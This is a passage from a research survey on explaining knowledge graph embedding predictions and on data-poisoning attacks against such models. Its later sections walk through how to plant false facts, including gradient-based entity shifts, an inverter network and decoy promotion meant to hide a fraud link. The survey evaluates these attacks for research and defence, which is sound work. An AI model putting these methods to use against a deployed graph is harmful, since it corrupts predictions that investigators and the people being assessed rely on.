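A surrogate is a simpler model trained to imitate a complicated one, and it can consist of readable rules. In *Effects of Locality and Rule Language on Explanations for Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, Galárraga (2023) builds such a surrogate by first labelling each triple as true if the embedding model scores it above a threshold and false otherwise. A rule-mining program then searches the graph for rules that predict these labels. Finally, logistic regression learns a weight for each rule so that the rules together reproduce the labels as closely as possible.

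The study examines two choices in this procedure. The first is whether rules may name particular entities. "A person born in a place speaks its official language" contains only variables, while "a person with US nationality speaks English" names the USA and English. The second is which triples the surrogate must imitate. A global surrogate covers all triples for a relation, a local one covers a cluster of triples with similar embeddings, and a per-instance one covers only triples that share the subject or object of a single prediction.

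Galárraga measured fidelity, or how well the surrogate imitates the model, by the area under the curve (AUC) and the MRR for predicting subjects. The AUC is the chance that the surrogate scores a triple the model accepts above one it rejects, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The table shows the results on FB15k-237, including those for HolE, another multiplicative model.

| Model | AUC: global, variables only | AUC: global, named entities | AUC: per-instance, named entities | MRR: global, variables only | MRR: global, named entities | MRR: per-instance, named entities |
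|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ComplEx | 0.71 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.13 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| TransE | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.45 |
| HolE | 0.66 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.27 | 0.50 |

Rules that name entities imitated the models much better on this dataset, and narrowing the scope improved the MRR further. On WN18RR and YAGO3-10, the program found no usable rules without named entities, and narrowing the scope had mixed effects. For ComplEx on WN18RR, moving from global to per-instance surrogates raised the AUC from 0.55 to 0.68 but lowered the MRR for subjects from 0.93 to 0.38.

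Better fidelity also came with far more rules. For TransE on FB15k-237, allowing named entities increased the number of distinct rules from about 1,000 to 193,000, of which 134,000 received a nonzero weight. For ComplEx, local surrogates with named entities used 507,000 rules. Each rule is readable, but there are too many for anyone to read. Even so, these rules covered only 130 of the 237 relations, and per-instance surrogates could explain at most 2,782 of about 20,000 facts.

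Individual rules can still expose undesirable behaviour. One of the highest-ranked rules for ComplEx was that a person whose profession is author is male, which Galárraga attributes to gender bias in the source data. The rules also differed between models. ComplEx had global rules with named entities for 47 relations, but shared at least one such rule with TransE for only three of them.

These differences may come from the models themselves, but they may also come from the mining program and the regression. If two rules nearly always give the same result, the regression can put most of the weight on either one and imitate the model equally well. Galárraga points out that the rules show regularities the models preserve, but not causality. The author rule, for example, shows that ComplEx's predictions about gender are associated with profession. To find out whether the predictions depend on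 profession, an analyst would have to change the recorded professions and retrain the model.

### KGEPrisma and the neighbourhood of a prediction

*From Latent to Lucid* (Wehner, Iliopoulou and colleagues, 2024) presents KGEPrisma, which also fits a simple model near one prediction but searches the embedding space for evidence. The method assumes that entities with similar embeddings have similar surroundings in the graph. To explain the prediction that Alice knows Bob, it finds the 40 training triples with the closest embeddings and keeps the pairs of entities connected by "knows". For each pair, it makes a negative example by replacing one entity at random.

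KGEPrisma then lists the patterns around each pair, such as "the first person knows someone who works with the second", and fits a classifier to tell real pairs from random ones by how often each pattern occurs. The patterns that help the classifier most become the explanation, which can be presented in three forms. The rule form is "Alice knows Bob if she knows someone who works with him". The instance form identifies that person as Tom, whom Alice knows and who works with Bob. The analogy form shows the same pattern for a similar pair, Carol and Dave, who are already known to be acquainted.

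This classifier is trained to predict whether a triple is in the graph, not to imitate the embedding model's scores, so a false triple that the model scores highly still counts as negative. The model affects the explanation only by determining which training triples are close and how much weight they get. KGEPrisma therefore finds patterns that distinguish real facts in the region that the model determines, and it is a further assumption that the model relies on those patterns.

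The choice of region can also be unstable. In its simplest form, KGEPrisma represents a triple by joining its three embeddings end to end and compares triples by Euclidean distance. Rescaling one coordinate of every entity embedding in DistMult, and adjusting the same coordinate of every relation embedding to compensate, changes these distances but no scores. Two versions of DistMult that make identical predictions could therefore receive different explanations.

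Wehner and colleagues tested the explanations by deleting the facts in them and retraining the model. They used 30 targets from FB15k-237 and ten runs. The table gives the targets' MRR after retraining. It includes KGEPrisma with two of its three classifiers, a decision-tree classifier and HSIC-Lasso, which selects patterns by their statistical dependence on the labels.

| Deleted facts | TransE | DistMult | ConvE |
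|---|---|---|---|
| None, only retraining | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Random path near the target | 0.96 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Kelpie | 0.94 | 0.37 | 0.49 |
| KGEPrisma, decision trees | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.32 |
| KGEPrisma, HSIC-Lasso | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.11 |

No method had much effect on TransE. Its best predictions were mainly loops that connect an entity to itself, such as Kansas City being a place in Kansas City, and these do not depend on surrounding facts. But KGEPrisma reduced DistMult's MRR to zero, which means the right entities fell far down the ranking in every run.

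The number of deletions might partly explain such an extreme result. The researchers deleted every fact that matched the chosen pattern, whereas Kelpie deleted at most a few facts and the random control deleted a single path. A common pattern could match a large share of an entity's facts, and deleting them all might ruin the entity's embedding even if the pattern had no special importance for the prediction. The comparison would be more informative if every method, including the random control, had deleted the same number of facts.

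### What the methods need and what they cost

The methods differ in their access to the model, the form of their explanations and the computation they need. The times for Kelpie and eXpath are averages from the comparison by Sun and colleagues.

| Method | What it needs | What it returns | What it examines | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kelpie | The graph, the embeddings and a way to train one more | Up to four facts about one entity | The original model with one new embedding | 66 seconds per prediction |
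| Kelpie++ | The same, plus the classes of entities | Groups of similar facts | The original model with one new embedding | Often less than half as many estimates as Kelpie |
| Imagine | The same as Kelpie, plus a way to group entities | New facts that would change the prediction | The original model with one new embedding | New embeddings to test the candidates |
| eXpath | The same as Kelpie | Facts with supporting paths and rules | The original model and rule counts in the graph | 26 seconds per prediction |
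| KE-X | The graph and the model's parameters | A subgraph | The original model | Scoring candidate facts |
| Power-Link | A link predictor that is a graph neural network | Paths | The graph neural network itself | Extracting up to thousands of paths |
| KGEx | The graph and the model's outputs | Sets of facts | Second models trained to imitate the original | Training the second models |
| Surrogate rules | The graph and the model's scores, plus embeddings for local clusters | Weighted rules | A logistic regression trained to imitate the model | Mining up to hundreds of thousands of rules |
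| KGEPrisma | The graph and the embeddings | Rules, facts or analogies | A classifier trained on nearby facts in the graph | Fitting a small classifier, with no retraining |

Single-fact methods are much faster. CRIAGE chose facts for 100 DistMult targets on FB15k-237 in 75 seconds, about the time Kelpie takes to explain one or two predictions, although the tests used different computers and models. Kelpie's extra time is most worthwhile in dense graphs, where a prediction is more likely to have several independent sources of support.

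The choice of method also determines which facts an investigator can find. Suppose the model links Sam to Joe partly because Ann works with Joe. When Kelpie explains why Joe ranks first for Sam, it will not return that fact, because the fact does not mention Sam. CRIAGE could return it, but only by itself. Among the methods that return sets, eXpath could select it together with a fact about Sam if the graph contains a path or rule connecting them.

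## Testing whether an explanation is true of the model

An explanation that makes sense to an investigator may still be wrong about the model. An explanation is faithful if the model relied on the facts it cites, even if those facts look odd. Whether a person would find the facts convincing is a separate question, and so is whether they help a person predict or correct the model.

An explanation can be accurate about the model even if people find it unconvincing, as an example in *LinkLogic* (Kumar-Singh, Polleti and colleagues, 2024) shows. The researchers trained ComplEx on FB13, a part of Freebase with 13 relations, which include parent, child and spouse but not sibling. Part of the explanation for the prediction that Edith Frank was Anne Frank's parent was that Anne was the spouse of Margot Frank. Margot was Anne's sister, so nobody would find this convincing. But it may well be accurate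 about the model, which apparently used "spouse", another symmetric relation, as a substitute for the missing "sibling". The same thing happened in ten explanations. When the researchers added sibling facts and retrained the model, it correctly treated six of the ten pairs as siblings. An absurd explanation like this is also useful because it exposes a gap in the graph that an operator can fill.

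The opposite case, where an explanation is plausible but not true of the model, is more dangerous in an investigation. A shared bank account sounds like a good reason to link Sam to Joe even if the model would link them without it.

### Removing the explanation

In a removal test, the researchers delete the cited facts, retrain the model from scratch and see how far the target falls. Lonardi and colleagues define the effect of a set of facts X as

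effect(X) = rank after training on G without X − rank after training on G

*Hakken* (2026) describes how to estimate such effects during the search for an explanation. A second model, trained only once, approximates how the original model would respond to changes in the graph. This is reasonable for a search, but a test of the explanation should retrain the original model, because a test that relies on the approximation will repeat any error in it.

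The effect means little without two controls. One is to retrain on the unchanged graph with other seeds, because Méroué and colleagues found that the seed alone can change the top answer. The other is to delete an equal number of random facts about the same entities. Suppose that over ten seeds Joe's average rank is 2 on the unchanged graph, 4 after deleting three random facts about Sam, and 7 after deleting the three cited facts. Of the six lost places, one is then due to retraining, two to losing any three facts, and three to the choice of facts. The random deletions also need several draws, since a single draw might include an important fact.

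Few published comparisons meet this standard. Wehner and colleagues used both controls but did not delete equal numbers of facts. To save computation, researchers tend to delete the explanations for all their targets together and retrain only once. A fact deleted for one target may then damage another, so the random control must delete the same total number of facts, spread over the same targets.

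### Keeping only the explanation

A sufficiency test checks whether the cited facts are enough to produce the prediction. The strictest version would be to train the model on those facts alone. Lonardi and colleagues point out that this is impractical for embedding models, because a handful of triples cannot produce meaningful embeddings.

Instead of running this test, Rossi and colleagues had Kelpie copy the facts to ten other entities, less than 0.1% of those in FB15k-237. This substitute also changes what counts as an explanation. If a graph records that Paris is in Île-de-France, Île-de-France is in France, and France is in Europe, these facts together are enough to place Paris in Europe. But Kelpie can copy only facts about Paris, so it would return only the first.

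KGExplainer comes closer to the strict test by training a graph neural network to imitate the embedding model. It then retrains on the explanation while keeping the embeddings outside the target's neighbourhood fixed. But the fixed embeddings come from training on the whole graph, so they can carry information the explanation does not contain.

A sufficiency test needs the same controls as a removal test. Researchers who add three of Sam's facts to another person should also retrain with three random facts added to that person instead, and again with nothing added.

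The choice of measure also matters. *RAW-Explainer* (2025), a study of graph neural networks, reports the MRR of the true answers on the explanation alone and on the graph without it. It mainly aims to find patterns that support the true answer, which it distinguishes from explaining the model's behaviour. A set of facts could support the true answer well even if a particular model made little use of them.

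### Effect against brevity

Deleting a longer explanation usually has a larger effect, so comparing explanations by effect alone favours methods that return more facts. Lonardi and colleagues therefore define explanation as a problem with two goals, maximising the effect and minimising the number of facts. One explanation is better than another only if it is at least as good on both goals and strictly better on at least one. If deleting one fact lowers a target's rank from 1st to 16th and deleting two lowers it to 31st, neither explanation is better, and both are on the Pareto front, the set of explanations that no other explanation beats.

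The definition leaves out the limits of particular methods. For example, CRIAGE considers only facts that have the same object as the target, but this is a shortcut in the search, not part of what an explanation is. Counting facts can still be awkward, because a single group from Kelpie++ may stand for six films and could arguably count as one reason or six.

The table gives more detail on their experiment with ComplEx and 50 top-ranked predictions from FB15k-237. It includes a method by Betz and colleagues that uses rules mined from the graph to select a fact.

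| Method | Average number of facts | Average fall in rank | MRR after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kelpie | 3.92 | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| Direct-Del | 1 | 0.30 | 0.89 |
| Kelpie, one fact | 1 | 0.28 | 0.88 |
| Rule-based method | 1 | 0.16 | 0.93 |
| CRIAGE | 1 | 0.14 | 0.97 |

Kelpie and Direct-Del are on the Pareto front when the effect is measured by the average fall in rank. When it is measured by the loss of MRR, the one-fact version of Kelpie replaces Direct-Del. Direct-Del and one-fact Kelpie differ by only one in the number of predictions that stayed first, so the experiment cannot really distinguish them. The full version of Kelpie had a larger effect, but this is hard to interpret because it deleted about 196 facts while the other methods deleted at most 50, and there was no control that deleted either number of facts at random.

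An average can hide how few predictions changed. CRIAGE's average fall of 0.14 places comes from just two predictions, which fell seven places in total. MRR can also mislead, because it gives most weight to changes near the top of the ranking. If two targets both start in 2nd place, moving them to 3rd and 3rd gives an MRR of 0.33, while moving them to 2nd and 4th gives 0.38, although the total fall is two places either way. Lonardi and colleagues recommend reporting several measures along with the length of the explanations, and examining individual targets when some matter more than others.

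### LinkLogic and the family benchmark

LinkLogic tests explanations without deleting facts or retraining. To explain why the model gives Leopold Mozart as Maria Mozart's parent, it makes 1,000 copies of their two embeddings with random noise added and scores the prediction with each one. It also scores facts and two-step paths that involve either person, such as "Maria's parent is Anna, and Anna's spouse is Leopold". A linear regression then selects a few paths whose scores rise and fall with the prediction's score. Kumar-Singh and colleagues measure fidelity by R², the share of the variation in the prediction's score that the regression accounts for on fresh noisy copies.

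The researchers sampled 100 true facts for each relation in FB13 and made false versions by replacing the object with another entity of the same type. True facts had an average fidelity of 0.29 and an average of 1.9 paths per explanation, compared with 0.01 and 0.2 for false facts. The researchers describe this as a "reluctance" to explain false facts, but much of the difference may come from how the regression is set up. It predicts −log(1 − p), where p is the model's score on a scale of 0 to 1. The average p was 0.77 for true facts and 0.03 for false ones, which gives values of about 1.47 and 0.03. The values for a false fact vary so little that the regression's fixed penalty on large weights would tend to eliminate every path.

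The model had also already rejected these false facts, whereas a successful poisoning attack produces a false prediction with a high score. The experiment gives no reason to expect low fidelity for such a prediction.

To test whether the explanations were sensible, Kumar-Singh and colleagues built a benchmark of 6,260 parent facts, each with a list of commonsense paths given a confidence of 1 or 0.5. A path through a sibling gets 1, because the researchers define siblings as people who share both parents. A path through the other parent's spouse gets 0.5. The fact that Leopold has another child, Wolfgang, also gets 1, although on its own it proves nothing about Maria. When only the top path counted, LinkLogic scored about 40% higher than a baseline that ranked paths by the model's own scores, but the gap narrowed as more paths counted.

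In another check, the researchers let LinkLogic use the reverse of the target, such as (Leopold, child, Maria). It ranked that fact first 95% of the time. This is reassuring, but it does not show that the model learned the target from the reversed fact. In ComplEx, a fact and its reverse always have equal scores if the embedding of "child" is the conjugate of the embedding of "parent", whatever noise LinkLogic adds to the people's embeddings. The regression would then select the reversed fact even if it had never been in the training graph. The false marriage of Anne and Margot Frank is similar, since a removal test cannot delete a fact that is not in the graph. LinkLogic can therefore show which relations are connected in a model, but not which training facts produced the connection.

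The study used one embedding model, one data source and one baseline. Most of the family facts also appeared in the training data in at least one direction, so the explanations mainly concerned facts the model was trained on.

### Helping someone predict the model

An explanation can also help a person guess what the model will answer. *GRAINSACK* (Barile, d'Amato and Fanizzi, 2025) presents a software library that tests this automatically, with a large language model in place of the person. The library trains an embedding model, selects true facts that the model ranks first and generates explanations for them. It then prompts the language model to complete each query twice, with and without the explanation. The explanation scores 1 if the language model gives the embedding model's answer only with the explanation, −1 if only without it, and 0 otherwise. For example, if the embedding model's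 answer is Joe, and the language model answers Ann without the explanation and Joe with it, the score is 1.

The library reports the distribution of scores as well as the average, because an average of 0 can come from four explanations that make no difference or from two helpful and two harmful ones. It includes CRIAGE, Direct-Del, Kelpie and Kelpie++, along with baselines that pick random facts sharing the target's subject, relation or object. The example set-ups use ComplEx and TransE on the graphs DB100K and YAGO4-20, with Llama 3.1 as the language model. Barile and colleagues left the benchmark results to future work, and the only score they report is 9.49 out of 10 from a program that checks code quality.

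The scoring method comes from *LP-DIXIT* (2025), by the same three researchers, who found that it agreed overall with users' evaluations and that explanations with a single fact were the most effective. GRAINSACK lets others repeat the comparison with user ratings on FR200K, a graph of French royal families with 2,125 entities and 12,357 triples. Those users rated how intuitive each explanation was, but people can find an intuitive explanation convincing even if it doesn't help them predict what the model will do. The library's two synthetic datasets have no user ratings, only explanations derived from rules that the researchers assume are good. d'Amato lists a dedicated user study among the next steps.

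A language model may also be a poor substitute for a person. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had language models predict the outputs of text classifiers. The classifiers were wrong on half of the test examples, so always giving the correct label would score 0.5. With only the task description and the class names, the language models scored above 0.7 on several datasets, and explanations added little. In a task with dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method described the dentist class by words such as "Professor" and another by words such as "teeth", yet both scored 0.712. When the researchers hid the class names, the best explanation was a trivial one that revealed the hidden name.

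These experiments did not involve knowledge graphs, but GRAINSACK could have similar problems. A language model may already be able to identify the parents of a French king without an explanation, and then no explanation can score above 0. A fact that names the predicted entity may also reveal the answer, as Obama's presidency of the USA reveals his nationality. Random facts about the target's object would do the same, so they are the most informative of the library's baselines. Poché and colleagues recommend including more of the model's errors in such tests. GRAINSACK selects only correct predictions, but a security analyst most needs help with the wrong ones.

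*An Empirical Study of the Consistency between Protocols for Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a separate paper by GRAINSACK's developers, compared evaluation procedures on the path-based method CrossE and found their results consistent overall. But agreement between average scores would not guarantee that an individual explanation passes every test.

### When an attacker would get the same score

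A removal test gives the highest score to whichever removal damages the prediction most, so it scores explainers and attackers the same way. Direct-Del, for example, began as an attack but is on the Pareto front of explanations in the comparison by Lonardi and colleagues. A fair objection is that damaging a prediction is not the same as understanding it.

Saying that the model ranks Joe first because of a payment implies that it would not rank him first without it. Deleting the payment and retraining the model tests that claim. An attacker who chooses the same payment to delete has found something the ranking really depends on, whatever the attacker's motive.

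This defence works only if the damage is specific to the prediction being explained. Deleting every fact about Sam would leave the model almost nothing to learn about him, so Joe would fall in the ranking, along with the right answers to every other query about Sam. The explanation would score highly without identifying any particular reason for the link to Joe. Limiting the number of deleted facts helps, and so would checking whether the model's other predictions about Sam stay the same after the deletion. Even a specific effect does not show how the model combined the facts, and the test can still miss redundant ones.

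Lonardi and colleagues extend the idea of explanation to added facts, which earlier studies mostly treated as attacks. They call an added fact a latent explanation if it changes the prediction and a generative model of the graph gives it a high probability. The probability requirement rules out implausible facts, but a careful attacker would also choose facts that look probable.

### When the cited facts may be planted

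Suppose the explanation for Sam's link to Joe is a recorded payment, and Sam says somebody forged the record. If the explanation passes a removal test with both controls, the analyst may conclude that the model's ranking of Joe depends on that record. Passing the test is not evidence that the payment took place. Someone who wanted to incriminate Sam would have picked a record with a strong influence on the model, so a forged payment might pass the test more easily than a genuine one.

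In *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, Oh and Jin (2026) argue more generally that neither accurate predictions nor faithful explanations show that a model reaches its answers in the way the world produces them. Accurate predictions show that the model's outputs match what happens in the world, and a faithful explanation matches the model. Improving either one still does not show that the two processes are the same. They conclude that explanations can supply hypotheses, which then need outside support. Their argument applies even to a model that predicts perfectly. In a contested case, the analyst also cannot assume that the prediction is correct, because a targeted attack can corrupt one prediction while the model's overall accuracy stays normal.

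A removal test can still clarify how much the prediction adds to the case. If Joe loses first place without the payment, the prediction depends on the disputed record, and the analyst should not count the two as independent evidence against Sam. If Joe stays first across several seeds, the link does not depend on the payment alone, although the remaining support may include other forged facts. An explanation built from training facts also cannot include a fact that someone has deleted, so it may leave out evidence in Sam's favour. To find out whether the payment is genuine, the analyst has to look outside the graph, for example at the bank's ledger or a log of who added the triple and when.

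## Planting false facts to see what a model has learned

Planting a false fact shows how the model responds to something new, whereas deleting a fact shows how far a prediction depends on what the graph already contains. For example, if a planted payment makes the model link Karl to Bob, the model may have learned that payments go with personal ties. The earliest attacks of this kind, from 2019 to 2021, assume white-box access, so the attacker can read the trained embeddings to choose the false facts.

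### Why additions are harder than deletions

Pezeshkpour and colleagues count up to 4.5 million false facts that an attacker could add for a single target in YAGO3-10, even if each must have the same object as the target. CRIAGE can score every possible deletion for a target, but there are too many possible additions for it to score them all.

An addition also tends to do less damage, because the facts that support the target stay in the graph. In *Data Poisoning Attack against Knowledge Graph Embedding* (2019), Zhang, Zheng and colleagues tried both kinds of attack on 100 test facts from WN18, the older version of WN18RR. One deletion per target lowered TransE's MRR from 0.39 to 0.11, while six additions per target lowered it only to 0.21. WN18 probably exaggerates the difference. According to *Bringing Light Into the Dark* (2020), a large comparison of embedding models, about 94% of WN18's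 test facts have an inverse in the training data, so one deletion can often remove a target's main support.

### Pushing an entity in a chosen direction

The direct attack by Zhang and colleagues first works out where one of the target's entities should move, then looks for false facts that would move it there. They move entities because each relation occurs in so many facts that a few additions would hardly change its embedding. The score of the target falls fastest when the subject moves against the gradient:

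ε* = −ε ∂f(s, r, o)/∂s

Here ε sets the size of the step. Zhang and colleagues did not test DistMult, but its formula makes the calculation simple. If Sam is at (1.0, 0.5), allied_with at (0.8, 0.4) and Joe at (1.0, 0.2), the gradient of the score with respect to Sam's vector is the elementwise product of the other two vectors, (0.8, 0.08). Subtracting half of this gradient moves Sam to (0.6, 0.46) and lowers the score of (Sam, allied_with, Joe) from 0.84 to 0.52.

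Each candidate fact (Sam, r′, o′) then receives a benefit score, in which λ₂ and λ₃ are adjustable weights:

λ₂ f(s + ε*, r′, o′) − λ₃ f(s, r′, o′)

If both weights are 1 and the embeddings of r′ and o′ multiply to (−0.5, 0.5), the fact scores −0.25 at Sam's old position and −0.07 at the new one, a benefit of 0.18. Training on this fact would tend to move Sam toward the new position, because the fact is more plausible there. A fact with the product (0.6, 0.4) would work against that move, since its score drops from 0.80 to 0.54.

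Scoring millions of candidates takes too long, so Zhang and colleagues scored a random sample. This cut the time to 3.4 seconds per target on a laptop, but the sample may not include the best candidates.

Their indirect attack is meant to be harder to notice because the attacker plants facts about a neighbour such as Ann, rather than about Sam or Joe. These facts move Ann's embedding, which in turn moves Sam's because an existing fact connects them. An auditor who checked only the facts about Sam and Joe would miss the planted ones. The effect weakens as it passes from one entity to the next, especially when many other facts hold an entity's embedding in place, so the attacker favours paths through entities with few facts. The indirect attack also needs many more added facts per target than the direct attack, with 20 rather than 6 on WN18 and 60 rather than 8 on FB15k, the older version of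 FB15k-237.

The table shows the targets' MRR. TransR is a variant of TransE that projects entities into a separate space for each relation. There are as many random facts as facts in the direct attack, and the random facts concern the target's own entities.

| Dataset | Model | Before | Random facts | Direct attack | Indirect attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WN18 | TransE | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.32 |
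| WN18 | TransR | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.22 | 0.34 |
| WN18 | RESCAL | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| FB15k | TransE | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| FB15k | TransR | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| FB15k | RESCAL | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

On WN18, the direct attack clearly lowers MRR more than adding random facts does. The FB15k results are too close to support a conclusion, because no attack lowers MRR by more than 0.03, and random additions raised RESCAL's MRR on WN18 by as much.

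### CRIAGE-Add and its inverter network

CRIAGE-Add, the part of CRIAGE that handles additions, avoids sampling by calculating what the ideal false fact would look like. It assumes, as CRIAGE does for deletions, that only the object's embedding moves. The estimated change in the target's score is

(1 − φ) z · (H + φ(1 − φ)z′z′ᵀ)⁻¹ z′

Here z′ and φ describe the planted fact, while z and H are the same as in the formula for deletions. The planted fact moves the object's embedding towards z′, so the attacker wants a z′ that points away from z. The factor 1 − φ helps the attacker, because training moves the embedding more for facts that the model scores as implausible.

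For Sam and Joe, z is (0.8, 0.2). Suppose that z′ is (−0.6, −0.4) and that H is the identity matrix. The planted fact scores −0.68, which makes φ about 0.34. Joe's embedding moves from (1.0, 0.2) to about (0.64, −0.04), and the score of (Sam, allied_with, Joe) falls from 0.84 to 0.51.

The formula changes smoothly with z′, so a gradient search can find the best vector without listing candidates. To turn that vector into a fact, Pezeshkpour and colleagues train an inverter network for each model and dataset. The embedding model converts a subject and relation into a vector as usual, and the network learns to recover the subject and relation from the vector. It recovered both correctly for 89.5% to 98.0% of test pairs.

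Those percentages are for vectors that came from real pairs. The gradient search may end at a vector that no real pair produces, and the network must then return some pair whose effect could be weaker than the estimate. Pezeshkpour and colleagues checked the estimates on the small Nations and Kinship graphs by adding 200 random facts per target, one at a time, and retraining. The estimated and true rankings of the facts had correlations of 0.95 and 0.99. But the attack uses the most extreme facts it can find, and a first-order estimate is least dependable for those.

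The planted facts are mostly nonsense. CRIAGE-Add attacked the prediction that Princess Henriette is a parent of Violante Bavaria by planting the fact that Al Jazira Club plays for Violante Bavaria. It attacked the prediction that a footballer was born in Amsterdam by planting the fact that a Polish district has the gender Amsterdam. Pezeshkpour and colleagues observe that most of the attacks are attempts to change the object's type. If a football club "plays for" Violante, she starts to resemble a team, and a team is unlikely to be someone's child. This fits the finding by Hubert and colleagues that embedding models quickly learn which types of entity a relation allows. A person reading the new facts would also spot many of them at once, because the types don't fit the relations.

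A variant called CRIAGE-FT tries to raise the score of the false answer ranked just below the target, rather than change the target's own score. CRIAGE-Best uses either CRIAGE-Add or CRIAGE-FT, whichever has the larger estimated effect. CRIAGE-FT usually did more damage than CRIAGE-Add. Pezeshkpour and colleagues attribute this to the lack of existing evidence about a false answer, which makes its score easier to change with a few planted facts.

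### How the choice of targets changes the result

Pezeshkpour and colleagues attacked all the test facts and, separately, 100 "uncertain" ones, which were the correct predictions with the smallest lead over the best wrong answer. The table gives Hits@1 as a percentage.

| Model and dataset | Targets | Before | Random facts | CRIAGE-Add | CRIAGE-Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistMult, YAGO3-10 | all | 37.0 | 34.9 | 29.1 | 26.9 |
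| DistMult, YAGO3-10 | uncertain | 100 | 87.6 | 58.0 | 49.3 |
| ConvE, YAGO3-10 | all | 41.2 | 38.4 | 36.9 | 31.9 |
| ConvE, YAGO3-10 | uncertain | 100 | 83.0 | 61.5 | 54.8 |
| DistMult, WN18 | all | 93.1 | 91.1 | 86.4 | 77.9 |
| DistMult, WN18 | uncertain | 100 | 90.4 | 81.2 | 72.7 |
| ConvE, WN18 | all | 93.3 | 90.1 | 87.8 | 79.1 |
| ConvE, WN18 | uncertain | 100 | 89.7 | 87.6 | 78.4 |

For DistMult on YAGO3-10, Hits@1 fell by 50.7 points on the uncertain targets but only 10.1 points on all test facts. Part of this gap arises because only 37% of all test facts ranked first to begin with, so their Hits@1 could not have fallen by more than 37 points. As a share of the predictions that started in first place, the losses were about 51% for the uncertain targets and 27% for all test facts.

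The rest of the gap comes from the size of the lead. Suppose a planted fact lowers Joe's score from 0.84 to 0.79. Joe loses first place if Ann is next with 0.83 but keeps it if she has 0.30, although the planted fact has the same influence on his score in both cases. Some of the uncertain targets had such small leads that almost any disturbance displaced them. On YAGO3-10, random facts displaced 12.4% of the uncertain targets for DistMult and 17% for ConvE, and there was no control that retrained the models on an unchanged graph.

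In their attribution study, Bhardwaj and colleagues drew targets at random from the predictions that a model ranked first. Against DistMult on WN18RR, CRIAGE's additions lowered the MRR from 1.00 to 0.98, and random neighbouring additions lowered it to 0.99. Most of these targets probably scored well above the next candidate. Betz and colleagues found that the typical target in this experiment had its own reverse in the training data, which a single planted fact would have to outweigh.

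The two studies also used different datasets, training losses and measures, so the targets cannot explain the whole difference between a 2% loss and a 50.7-point one. The comparison within the CRIAGE study is cleaner because only the targets changed. The results on all test facts are a better guide to an operator's risk, because Karl needs one particular prediction to fail, and nothing suggests that it would be among those the model decided by the smallest margins.

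### Altering an influential fact

Bhardwaj and colleagues choose their own additions using the influence estimates they used for deletions. They find the neighbouring fact that most supports the target, then plant a copy that replaces the entity outside the target with the least similar entity in the graph. If (Ann, works_with, Joe) supports the link between Sam and Joe, the planted fact might be (Lisbon, works_with, Joe). This is meant to dilute the original fact's influence. The search is short because they compare each entity only with Ann, using cosine similarity in multiplicative models and distance in TransE.

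The table shows the targets' MRR on WN18RR after one addition per target. Direct-Add is the researchers' version of the direct attack by Zhang and colleagues. The last column gives the best result from any influence estimate.

| Model | Random neighbouring fact | Direct-Add | CRIAGE | Altered influential fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistMult | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| ComplEx | 0.97 | 0.95 | – | 0.86 |
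| ConvE | 0.99 | 0.99 | failed | 0.88 |
| TransE | 0.76 | 0.81 | – | 0.77 |

Altering an influential fact works better than the older attacks on the three multiplicative models, but is far weaker than deleting one. Alteration left about 78% of DistMult's targets in first place, while deletion left 16%. Direct-Add did about as well as adding random facts, which Bhardwaj and colleagues attribute to its sampling. It also added one fact per target here, compared with six or eight in the original experiments.

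On TransE, the altered facts did no better than random ones. The influential facts for its 15 targets are usually hierarchical, such as "A has part B". Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest that replacing A with another entity still makes B part of something larger, so the hierarchy that supports the prediction remains.

On FB15k-237, random facts planted anywhere in the graph lowered DistMult's MRR to 0.66, and the best method lowered it to 0.61. The problems that Betz and colleagues found in the deletion experiment on this dataset probably affect the additions too, so these results are weak evidence about the methods.

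### Promoting a decoy through an inference pattern

CRIAGE-FT's results suggest that an attacker does better by promoting a wrong answer than by weakening the right one. In a separate study, Bhardwaj and colleagues designed an attack based on this idea. In their example, a fraud detection model predicts that Karl is affiliated with Joe the mobster. The attacker chooses a decoy, Bob, who is not under suspicion, and plants facts that make the model infer a tie between Karl and Bob. If the model then ranks Bob above Joe, the true link moves down its list of predictions.

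The attacker must plant other facts from which the model will infer (Karl, affiliated_with, Bob). Planting that fact directly would not count as a success, because filtered ranking skips facts already in the graph. There are three ways to get the model to infer it, each based on an inference pattern.

| Pattern | Planted facts | Inferred decoy |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetry | (Bob, affiliated_with, Karl) | (Karl, affiliated_with, Bob) |
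| Inversion | (Bob, has_affiliate, Karl) | (Karl, affiliated_with, Bob) |
| Composition | (Karl, paid_into, Account7) and (Account7, owned_by, Bob) | (Karl, affiliated_with, Bob) |

This breaks the search into small steps. A symmetry attack needs only a decoy, an inversion attack also needs an inverse relation, and a composition attack needs two relations and an entity to connect them.

#### Finding the relations

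The attacker finds suitable relations by simple algebra on the relation embeddings. In TransE, if (x, r, y) and (y, r′, x) are both true, then x + r ≈ y and y + r′ ≈ x. Adding the two gives

r + r′ ≈ 0

so the inverse of r is the relation whose embedding is closest to −r. Likewise, if x + r₁ ≈ y and y + r₂ ≈ z, then going from x to z takes r₁ + r₂. The attacker therefore looks for the pair of relations whose sum is closest to r. FB15k-237 has 56,169 ordered pairs of relations, which a computer can check quickly.

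For multiplicative models, Bhardwaj and colleagues assume that a true triple satisfies x ∘ r ≈ y, where ∘ means multiplying coordinate by coordinate. By the same reasoning, r ∘ r′ ≈ 1 if r′ is the inverse of r, and r₁ ∘ r₂ ≈ r if r₁ and r₂ compose to r. If the vector for affiliated_with is (0.8, 0.4), its inverse should be near (1.25, 2.5), and relations with vectors (1.6, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.8) compose to affiliated_with exactly.

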